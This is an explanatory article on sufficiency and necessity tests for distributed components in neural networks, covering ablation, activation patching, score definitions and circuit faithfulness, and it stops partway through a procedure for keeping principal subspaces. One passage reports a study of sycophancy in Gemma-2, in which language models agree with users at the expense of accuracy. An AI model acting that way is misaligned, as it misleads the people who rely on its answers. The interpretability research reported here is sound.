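# Sufficiency and necessity tests for distributed components in neural networks

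## Components, subspaces and the meaning of necessary and sufficient

Sufficiency and necessity tests are experiments for deciding which part of a neural network performs a given function. In a keep test, a researcher keeps only a chosen part of some layer's output and replaces the rest with a neutral value. The part counts as sufficient if most of the function remains. In a deletion test, she replaces only the chosen part, which counts as necessary if most of the function disappears. Both tests are common in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations.

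Sufficiency and necessity tests often disagree. Suppose that one layer of a language model outputs 768 numbers for each word, and that without this layer the model can no longer name the city where a landmark stands. A researcher keeps eight fixed combinations of these numbers and replaces all other variation with averages, and the model names the right city again. She then restores the layer and removes the eight combinations one at a time, and the model still names the right city after every removal. By these tests, the eight combinations are sufficient together, but no single one is necessary. Such disagreement also occurs in practice. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes sets of 53 to 92 neurons that pass a sufficiency test, although deleting them lowers accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points in most of the cases tested.

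### What a component writes

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, an activation vector, for each token. The vector that runs through the network from the first layer to the last is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer computes an update and adds the update to the running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

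$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. It follows that the stream at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus every output that the layers have added so far. A component is any unit of the network that writes such an output vector.

The two most important kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each token in the text and outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, passes each entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix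 to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are neurons in the narrow sense, though many researchers also use the word for a single coordinate of any activation vector.

Because outputs add up, removing a component subtracts its output from the sum at the point where it writes, and everything after that point recomputes from the changed sum. The formula also leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues treat this rescaling as a roughly constant factor for a fixed input, but an experiment that alters the stream can also alter the factor. The additive picture is therefore only a good approximation to the network.

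### Directions, subspaces and principal component analysis

Take a component that writes only two numbers, one for each of two neurons, and suppose that on some input it writes $h = (8.6,\ 5.2)$. A direction is a vector of length one, for example $u = (0.8,\ 0.6)$. To project $h$ onto $u$, multiply the matching entries and add them,

$$8.6 \times 0.8 + 5.2 \times 0.6 = 10,$$

and then scale $u$ by the result, which gives $(8,\ 6)$. The remainder, $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, has length 1 and lies at right angles to $u$. Any vector splits in this way into a piece along $u$ and a piece at right angles to it, and the two pieces add back to the original.

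A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, eight independent directions span an eight-dimensional subspace. Its complement is everything at right angles to it and has 760 dimensions. A keep test on the subspace retains the projection of the component's output onto those eight dimensions and writes a baseline value into the other 760. A deletion test writes the baseline value into the eight dimensions and retains the other 760.

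Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions from data. The researcher records the component's output on many inputs, subtracts the average output, and finds the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The top $k$ directions span the principal subspace. Suppose the two-neuron component's outputs on four inputs, with the average subtracted, are $(8.6,\ 5.2)$, $(7.4,\ 6.8)$, $(-7.4,\ -6.8)$ and $(-8.6,\ -5.2)$. Along $u$ the four values are 10, 10, −10 and −10. Along the direction $(0.6,\ -0.8)$ they are 1, −1, 1 and −1. So $u$ is the top principal direction, with a variance of 100 against 1, or 99% of the total. The first neuron accounts for 64% of the same total variance and the second for 36%.

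A distributed component is one whose function spreads over many neurons or directions, none of which carries most of it. The same activity can be spread out in one description and compact in another. Among hundreds of neurons, each may contribute only a tiny share while a handful of directions still account for nearly all of the activity. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts represented across many units at once, and they note that Jeffrey Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. Neuroscientists have come to a similar view of the motor cortex, where research has found that a few population-wide patterns explain most of the variance in neural activity. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to judging claims about network circuits, draws on this research and warns that a computation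 may look localised when researchers study whole attention heads and distributed when they study neurons or subspaces.

How concentrated a real component is depends on its type. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured singular values, which express how far a set of recorded vectors extends along each of its main directions. In attention outputs, 74.7% of the singular values exceeded one hundredth of the largest, compared with all of them in MLP outputs and the residual stream. Attention outputs are therefore more compact, but three quarters of the directions is still a lot, so this result doesn't justify expecting every head to fit into eight dimensions.

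PCA finds the directions in which a component's output varies most, but these may not be the directions that matter for its function. Later layers may be barely affected by a large variation or depend heavily on a small one. Barez and colleagues add that PCA forces its directions to be orthogonal, while the features a network represents often overlap, and that PCA did worse than most rival methods in recent benchmarks on detecting and steering concepts. A principal subspace is therefore only a candidate for where the function lies, and testing it requires an intervention.

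### Necessary and sufficient in logic

In logic, X is sufficient for Y if Y holds whenever X does, and X is necessary for Y if Y never holds without X. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* illustrates both with the example that being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, and being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor. X is sufficient for Y exactly when Y is necessary for X, but X can be sufficient for Y without being necessary for it, and vice versa.

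Suppose a room has two reading lamps on one electrical circuit, and either lamp gives enough light to read by. The left lamp is sufficient, but it is not necessary, because the right lamp does just as well. Power in the circuit is necessary but not sufficient, since both lamps may be switched off. If someone unplugged each lamp in turn while leaving the other on, the room would never go dark.

### Necessary and sufficient as results of an experiment

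In logic, necessity and sufficiency are claims about what always or never happens, which no experiment on a network can establish. Researchers can instead change some activations and look at the output. Ablation removes a component, or part of one, from the computation. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no value that means "absent", so researchers have to put another value in place of what they ablate. This baseline value is usually zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input.

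Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher also runs it on "The Louvre is in" and swaps activations between the runs. Both prompts concern a location and have the same language and grammar, so a change in the answer suggests that the swapped activations carry the difference between the landmarks. Copying activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer "Rome". Copying from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain that answer.

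Copying activations in the two directions can identify different components. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of the word "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and produces "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring only the head does not repair it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its saved activation was computed from the correct head output and the correct word. In general, if a function needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. The results reverse if either A or B is enough, so restoring one repairs the function and corrupting one has no effect.

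A more exact statement needs a tolerance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) supplies one for the features of a model's input, and it carries over directly to parts of a component. Let $f(x)$ be the normal output on input $x$, $f_S(x)$ the output when only the set of parts $S$ survives, $f_{S^c}(x)$ the output when everything except $S$ survives, and $f_\varnothing(x)$ the output when nothing does. Then

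$$S \text{ is sufficient within } \varepsilon \text{ if } |f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \varepsilon,$$
$$S \text{ is necessary within } \varepsilon \text{ if } |f_{S^c}(x) - f_\varnothing(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

A set $S$ can be sufficient without being necessary because the parts outside it also carry important information. Necessity in this sense requires that deleting $S$ do as much damage as deleting everything. Barez and colleagues use a weaker standard and call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. If deleting a circuit removes a fifth of the function, the circuit is therefore necessary by their standard but falls far short of the stricter one. They observe that even with looser standards, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

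Whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient always depends on the inputs, the metric and the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used. For example, a test that swaps one landmark for another cannot detect the parts of the network that recognise a question about location, because both prompts contain such a question. Changing only the metric can also change the result. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for the smallest sufficient sets of neurons in simulated nervous systems, reports a circuit that needs ten of its searchable neurons for a task about oscillation but only four for a task about breadth, although the same motor activity underlies both tasks.

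The choice of baseline value can affect one test more than the other. In *Through the Looking Glass*, deleting the same components with each of the three usual baseline values gave results within seven points of one another, but the choice mattered a great deal when keeping a few components and replacing the rest. This is probably because a keep test usually replaces far more of the network with baseline values than a deletion test does.

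Patching and ablation also measure different quantities on the same component, so the component's importance depends on which intervention is used. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which several carriers (directions, each with a strength that depends on the input) add up to a decision. Patching a carrier moves the decision score by the difference between its strengths on the two inputs, while deleting it moves the score by its strength on the current input. For example, if a carrier counts towards the score with weight 1 and has strength 3 on one input and 0.1 on the other, patching the larger value into the second run shifts the score by 2.9, while deleting the carrier from that run shifts it by 0.1.

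### Lesions, stimulation and Pearl's probabilities

Neuroscientists used both tests long before they were applied to transformers. They destroy or silence a brain region to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and stimulate it to test whether its activity is sufficient to produce the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, describes a stimulation experiment in which electrical pulses in one area biased a monkey's choices in a categorisation task towards the option that matched the frequency tuning of the stimulated site. Pulses in another area did not. *The Neuroscience Lens* treats ablation as the counterpart of a lesion, and patching that restores a behaviour as the counterpart of stimulation. It also cautions that a necessary part need not perform the function in question. For example, the residual stream at the first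 layer is necessary for everything a transformer computes, but that does not make it part of any particular circuit.

Necessity and sufficiency tests have also given different results in brains. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving a memory. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that anyone who had planned experiments from those studies alone might have overlooked that the region can be sufficient for retrieval. It concludes that a failed necessity test shows that a region is dispensable under defined conditions, not that it is unimportant. Redundancy is one reason the two tests can give different results. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* remarks that people do not notice the death of single neurons because enough others keep contributing.

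The computer scientist Judea Pearl put both notions into the language of probability in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, restate his definitions for a possible cause $x$ and an outcome $y$. The probability of necessity is the chance that $y$ would not have happened without $x$, given that both did happen. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that $x$ would have produced $y$, given that neither happened. In their notation, where a prime means "did not happen" and a subscript marks what an intervention sets,

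$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y').$$

The two definitions condition on different cases. Necessity concerns cases where cause and outcome are both present, and sufficiency concerns cases where both are absent. Tian and Pearl note that neither quantity determines the other, and made-up rates show how far apart they can lie. Assume that exposure is as good as random and never prevents the outcome. Then both probabilities follow from the rate of the outcome with the cause and the rate without it:

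$$PN = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}, \qquad PS = \frac{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}{1 - P(y \mid x')}.$$

| Rate with the cause | Rate without it | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

The upper row fits a rare disease, where most exposed patients would have stayed healthy without the exposure, but exposing a healthy person seldom causes illness. The lower row resembles a redundant network, where the outcome nearly always occurs even without the cause, and the cause can produce it in most cases where it would otherwise be absent.

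Asking whether the outcome would have changed without a given factor can produce the answer "no" for every factor. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her for it. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Changing both facts would have got her the loan, but changing either one alone would not.

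## How keeping and deleting are scored on the same component

A component's output can have hundreds of directions, and a network can partly lose a function. Researchers therefore report each sufficiency or necessity test as a score, usually a fraction of the whole component's effect.

### Two scores over one gap

The component's output on a given input is $h = m + d$, where $m$ is its average output over many inputs and $d$ is the deviation from that average on this input. If $P$ is the projection onto the tested subspace, then $I - P$ is the projection onto the complement, and $d = Pd + (I-P)d$. The keep test replaces the output with $m + Pd$, and the deletion test replaces it with $m + (I-P)d$. For the two-neuron component with deviation $(8.6,\ 5.2)$, keeping the direction $u = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ gives $m + (8,\ 6)$, and deleting it gives $m + (0.6,\ -0.8)$. Any other baseline could replace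 $m$ without changing the algebra.

Let $F(h)$ be the network's measured performance when the component writes $h$ and everything after it runs as usual. Many studies use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a candidate token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. The gap between the intact and the fully ablated component is

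$$G = F(m+d) - F(m).$$

The sufficiency score $S(P)$ is the share of this gap that the keep test closes, and the necessity score $N(P)$ is the share that the deletion test opens:

$$S(P) = \frac{F(m+Pd) - F(m)}{G}, \qquad N(P) = \frac{F(m+d) - F(m+(I-P)d)}{G}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 with the component intact and 0 with it ablated. Keeping only the tested subspace gives 3.6, and deleting only that subspace gives 3.2. Then $S = 3.6/4 = 0.9$ and $N = 0.8/4 = 0.2$.

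Both scores divide by the gap between the network's performance with the component's actual output and its performance with the component's average output, so that gap must be well away from zero. Even when the average gap is large, some inputs may have tiny gaps, and dividing input by input would let those inputs dominate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) avoid this in *Whose Effect Is It?* by averaging the effects over all test pairs before dividing.

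Subtracting $F(m)$ also matters because some predictions come out the same even when nothing is kept, and a raw count of restored answers would include them in the kept part's score. *Through the Looking Glass* reports the share of such predictions as a "floor" for its keep tests.

### Deleting a part means keeping the rest

A keep test on the complement writes $m + (I-P)d$, which is exactly what a deletion test on the subspace writes. The two experiments are the same run of the network, so their scores must be linked:

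$$1 - S(I-P) = \frac{F(m+d) - F(m) - F(m+(I-P)d) + F(m)}{G} = N(P).$$

In the example, $N = 0.2$ means that the other directions alone restore 0.8 of the function. The tested subspace alone restores 0.9. Both can be true because each part can restore most of the function without the other.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a set as necessary if the network does no better with everything outside the set than with nothing. This corresponds to $S(I-P) = 0$, which by the identity is equivalent to $N(P) = 1$. A researcher who has run keep tests on a subspace and on its complement already has all four scores and needs no separate deletion test.

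### When the two scores agree

Suppose $F$ is an affine function of the component's output, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its entries. With $w$ for the vector of weights,

$$F(m+v) = F(m) + w \cdot v$$

for any deviation $v$. The gap is then $w \cdot d$. Keeping the subspace restores $w \cdot Pd$, and deleting it removes $w \cdot d - w \cdot (I-P)d$, which is again $w \cdot Pd$. So

$$S(P) = N(P) = \frac{w \cdot Pd}{w \cdot d}.$$

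Without this assumption, the identity gives

$$S(P) - N(P) = S(P) + S(I-P) - 1.$$

The right-hand side compares the sum of the two parts' separate effects with their combined effect. It is positive if the combined effect is smaller, as when the parts duplicate each other, and negative if it is larger. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how far the effects of the component's parts are from being additive.

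Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same quantity from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths that carry it. They call it an interaction effect. Their result concerns a whole component and everything that bypasses it, but the algebra carries over to two parts of one component. If $F$ is smooth, then

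$$F(m+d) - F(m+Pd) - F(m+(I-P)d) + F(m) = (Pd)^\top \bar{H}\, (I-P)d,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four outputs on the left. Dividing the left-hand side by $G$ gives $N(P) - S(P)$. The two scores can thus differ substantially only if the kept deviation, the deleted deviation and the curvature of the rest of the network are together large enough relative to the gap. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, $F$ need not be affine for the interaction to vanish. It is enough that each part's effect doesn't depend on the other part.

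Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the parts' effects add up, $S(P)$ exceeds 1 exactly when $S(I-P)$ is negative, meaning that the rest of the component pushes the answer the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this to first order (ignoring curvature) for parts of a state copied from one input into another. They cite a sentiment direction that scored 109.8%, where copying the whole state scored 100%. If the effects added up exactly, the remaining directions would have scored −9.8%.

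Scores can exceed 1 by much more when a training procedure chooses the subspace. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, a small model is given a film review, and one learned direction shifts its answer three times as far as the whole state does. The training had rewarded larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole state. A score above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a subspace isolates a function well, because the search may have left out the parts that oppose it.

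### OR, AND and sum

Consider a component whose output has two parts, A and B, at right angles to each other. Let $a$ be 1 if A survives and 0 if the baseline value replaces it, and define $b$ likewise for B. Three simple rules for the performance $F$ give three different results for A:

| Rule | $F$ | Sufficiency of A | Necessity of A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either part is enough | $a + b - ab$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
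| AND: both parts are needed | $ab$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: each part supplies half | $(a + b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In these rules, the product $ab$ is the interaction. It has a minus sign under OR and a plus sign under AND, and it does not appear in the sum.

Equal scores for keeping and deleting one subspace do not prove that a component is additive. Suppose a component has three parts and any two are enough. Keeping only one part scores 0 because one part is not enough, and deleting only that part also scores 0 because the other two are. In an additive component, the scores of the separate parts must add up to 1, so three equal parts would each score 1/3. Here the scores add up to 0, which shows that the component is far from additive.

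### Gaps that the metric creates

A difference between the scores need not come from anything inside the component. Suppose each of two parts adds 2 to the logit difference, and the effects simply add up. Without the component, the logit difference is −1 on one prompt and −3 on another. One surviving part raises these to 1 and −1, and both parts raise them to 3 and 1. Now score one part by three metrics, assuming that only two answers compete:

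| Metric | Starting at −1: $S$ | Starting at −1: $N$ | Starting at −3: $S$ | Starting at −3: $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Right answer ranked first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When scored by accuracy, the same two parts form an OR on one prompt and an AND on the other. Scoring by probability shows the same difference, but less strongly. The prompts differ only in how strongly the rest of the network favors the wrong answer.

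Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference corresponds to a direction in that stream, apart from normalisation, so the components' direct contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. They note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when a patch damages the model indiscriminately and lowers a wrong answer that the model had been confident about, so they advise checking the two answers separately. No choice of metric would make the network affine, because the later layers that process the component's output are nonlinear.

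Squared error creates a gap in a different way. Suppose the component contributes an amount $y$ to some output, and the tested part supplies a share $p$ of it. The researcher measures performance by how close the output comes to its intact value, using the negative of the squared error. Full ablation then costs $y^2$. Keeping only the part leaves an error of $(1-p)y$, and deleting only the part leaves an error of $py$. So

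$$S = 1 - (1-p)^2, \qquad N = p^2, \qquad S - N = 2p(1-p).$$

| Share supplied by the part | Sufficiency score | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

A part that supplies a tenth of a component's output has a sufficiency score of 0.19 and a necessity score of 0.01, even though the component has no redundancy. If ten such parts make up the component, the scores from deleting each in turn add up to 0.10, and a careless reader might conclude that the component has backups for nine tenths of its work.

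Converting both scores back to $p$ easily undoes this effect. If the contributions add up, $\sqrt{N}$ and $1 - \sqrt{1-S}$ both equal $p$. For example, $N = 0.01$ and $S = 0.19$ both give 0.1. If the two estimates of $p$ differ, squared error alone doesn't explain the gap between $N$ and $S$.

The gap between the two scores also depends on what the squared error measures, and it arises when several parts contribute to the same number. If the error is instead the squared distance between the component's edited and intact output vectors, parts at right angles contribute separately and the gap vanishes. For the two-neuron component, the squared length of the deviation is 101. Keeping $u$ leaves a squared error of 1 and deleting it leaves 100, so both scores are 100/101, or about 0.99. A nonlinear metric can therefore still give equal scores, as long as it has no cross term between the kept part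 and the deleted one.

Other measures of distance from the intact output behave similarly near zero. Many studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the outputs match and grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a deletion that shifts the logits half as far produces about a quarter of the divergence.

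### Scores that look comparable but are not

The link between the two scores holds only if both tests use the same metric, inputs, baseline value and gap. Published scores often differ in several of these.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2 to agree in order to keep the peace warmly, win approval, or avoid conflict. For each motive, they found the top eight principal directions of the difference from a neutral prompt. The sufficiency scores were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.40, and the necessity scores were 0.063, 0.008 and 0.012. They conclude that the representation is redundant.

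To measure sufficiency, Jain and colleagues added the average difference along the chosen directions to a neutral run and recorded what fraction of the full change in behaviour appeared. To measure necessity, they removed the directions from a sycophantic run and recorded the KL divergence of the next token's probabilities. They then subtracted the effect of removing random directions from both this result and the effect of zeroing the entire layer, and divided the first difference by the second. Zeroing a layer destroys much more than a tendency to agree, so the denominator is probably far larger than the effect of removing sycophancy alone. The two sets of scores could therefore differ widely even in a purely additive network, although the model may well be redundant.

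The same deletion can have very different necessity scores depending on the denominator. Suppose the deletion lowers the logit difference by 1, ablating the whole component lowers it by 4, and ablating the whole layer lowers it by 20. The score is 0.25 if the researcher divides by the effect of ablating the component, and 0.05 if they divide by the effect of ablating the layer.

Comparing a keep test on one set of directions with a deletion test on another causes a similar error. In the layer discussed earlier, eight directions together restored the right city, but removing any one of them had no effect. The first test covers all eight directions, while the second covers only one at a time. In a component that adds up eight equal parts, keeping all eight scores 1 and deleting one scores 1/8, so the two results would differ even without redundancy. The keep test on all eight directions should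 therefore be compared with the deletion of all eight.

Sufficiency and necessity tests can give different results when they use different baseline values, even in a linear model. Khemais builds an example from several carriers that each have strength 1 on one input and −1/2 on the other. On the second input, the decision score is −1. Patching any one carrier from the first input raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the decision. Setting that carrier to zero raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and doesn't change the decision. Khemais attributes the mismatch to redundancy. With two carriers, however, the score is −1 on one input and 2 on the other, and each carrier contributes 1.5 to the difference of 3. If both tests used the other input as the baseline and the decision score as the metric, each carrier would therefore score one half on both sufficiency and necessity.

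### The patching versions

Heimersheim and Nanda call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. Denoising copies a component's clean activations into the corrupted run to score its sufficiency, and noising copies its corrupted activations into the clean run to score its necessity. Both scores use the corrupted run as the baseline and are divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The complement here is everything in the network that bypasses the component.

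In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the head that copies "Nobel" therefore has $S = 0$ and $N = 1$, while the later neuron has $S = 1$ and $N = 1$. Everything relevant passes through the neuron, so the bypass isn't needed when the neuron is kept and can't replace it when it is deleted.

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of a circuit, a set of places that together carry all the relevant information, while noising finds members of the circuit. They illustrate the difference with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing what it passes elsewhere. Restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize", because the head then passes the restored information to the neuron without further patching. A researcher who instead corrupts everything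 outside the circuit must leave three paths clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

Denoising alone is therefore weak evidence about how a network normally works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a set of components "the mechanism" because patching them changes the behaviour, although other pathways may also be sufficient. It recommends running both denoising and noising as a practical step towards addressing this problem.

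Sufficiency and necessity scores can differ greatly in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model must complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Restoring one "name mover", a head that copies the right name, in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. Both changes are divided by the same gap, so the head's sufficiency score is nearly nine times its necessity score. For heads that detect the repeated name, restoring them alone did almost nothing, but corrupting them did damage because other heads depend on their output.

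How far the directions disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each kind of patching and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. When the corrupted prompt replaced the names with three different ones, so that no name repeated, it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. This fits the formula for the interaction, since prompts that differ more produce larger changes in both the component and its bypass.

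Small artificial transformers are poorly suited to finding disagreement between the keeping and deleting scores. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically zero interaction for every pair of component and input in 99 of 129 compiled programs. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects are mostly additive.

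### Parts of a component and parts of a circuit

To test part of a single component's output, the researcher records the output, splits it and edits it. The part she keeps has the same value it would have had without the edit, and only later layers respond to the change. In a test on a whole circuit, by contrast, she ablates everything outside the circuit, and the remaining components recompute their outputs from the inputs that are left. In the keep tests of *Through the Looking Glass*, for example, a remaining component reads only the token's initial vector and what the other remaining components have written.

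Using a component's saved activation or recomputing it can reverse the result of a sufficiency test. In the Nobel circuit, the neuron is sufficient if the researcher pastes in its saved activation. If she instead keeps only the neuron and recomputes its activation, it no longer receives "Nobel" from the ablated head, and the model fails to produce "Prize". The neuron's sufficiency score falls from 1 to 0, although its weights and role are the same.

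Deleting a component also differs from deleting the subspace it writes to. Suppose one head writes $(1,\ 0)$ to the residual stream and another writes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Ablating the first head leaves $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Projecting the direction $(1,\ 0)$ out of the stream leaves $(0,\ 0.8)$, because it also removes what the other head wrote along that direction. Khemais shows that the two operations are guaranteed to agree only if the surviving components write at right angles to the deleted subspace.

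The scores themselves carry over to circuits. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ a circuit and $M \setminus C$ everything outside it, and let $F$ of any set be the performance when only that set survives. Then

$$S(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus C)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} = 1 - S(M \setminus C).$$

### Faithfulness and completeness

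Researchers who study circuits more often use the terms faithfulness and completeness. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, defines both precisely. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does, meaning that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Faithfulness is therefore a form of sufficiency. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it achieved 87% of the full performance. The 87% equals $S(C)$ if the fully ablated model has a logit difference of zero.

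A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, each is perfectly faithful alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore also asks for completeness, which requires that the circuit and the model stay similar under damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

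should be small. The scores $S$ and $N$ correspond to the two extreme choices of $K$. If $K$ is empty, the incompleteness score compares the circuit with the intact model, and dividing it by the gap gives $|1 - S(C)|$. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares an empty model with everything outside the circuit, and the same division gives $|1 - N(C)|$. A complete circuit must therefore be sufficient and necessary, as Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, also conclude. It must pass every intermediate test as well.

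A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody runs the intermediate tests on all of them. For the GPT-2 circuit, random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small incompleteness scores. However, a search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the score found subsets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore faithful but not complete by the paper's definition.

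A third criterion, minimality, handles components that look unnecessary because they have substitutes. A component passes if removing some set of other components makes it matter. In the model with two identical circuits, a component of one circuit passes once the researcher has removed the other circuit. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

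Other ways of ablating the same circuit give different scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, at every position in the text. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, and ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.8. If the 3.68 drop is taken as the full gap, the circuit's sufficiency score is about 0.6 and its necessity score is about 1.3. The necessity score exceeds 1 because the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

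Part of the difference between 0.6 and 87% probably comes from the baseline value, since *Interpretability in the Wild* used averages over many reference prompts. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* likewise uses a more precise method and finds this circuit much less faithful than reported. It argues that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit must perform, so a set of prompts alone doesn't define a correct circuit.

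The method used to select a circuit can affect its necessity score more than the baseline value does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored the necessity of circuits from two automatic search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Averaged over six tasks, the EAP-IG circuits scored 0.56 with zeros as the baseline value and 0.59 with averages. The RelP circuits scored 0.11 with zeros and 0.14 with averages.

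Finally, both scores must concern the same function. Chang and Bergen searched language models for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. In one model with about a billion weights, 0.17% of the weights outside the token embeddings were enough to match such predictions closely (correlation 0.959). Deleting these small sets also drastically damaged the models' predictions in general. Chang and Bergen call the sets both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction. But they tested sufficiency on predictions from a single token and necessity on the models' ordinary performance, so the two results don't use the same performance gap, and the difference between them doesn't measure redundancy.

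## Why a few principal directions can restore a component

The activations of neurons in a distributed component often vary together. PCA captures this shared variation in a few directions, and keeping only those directions can restore the component's function even though nearly all of its dimensions are removed.

### The keep procedure

To run a keep test on a principal subspace, a researcher takes these steps:

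1. Record the component's output on many inputs and subtract the average $m$, which leaves the deviations $d$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C$, which is the average of $dd^\top$. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries show how strongly pairs of neurons vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $C$. These are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. Sort them from largest to smallest.
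4. Keep the top $k$ directions by forming the projection $P_k = u_1u_1^\top + \dots + u_ku_k^\top$.
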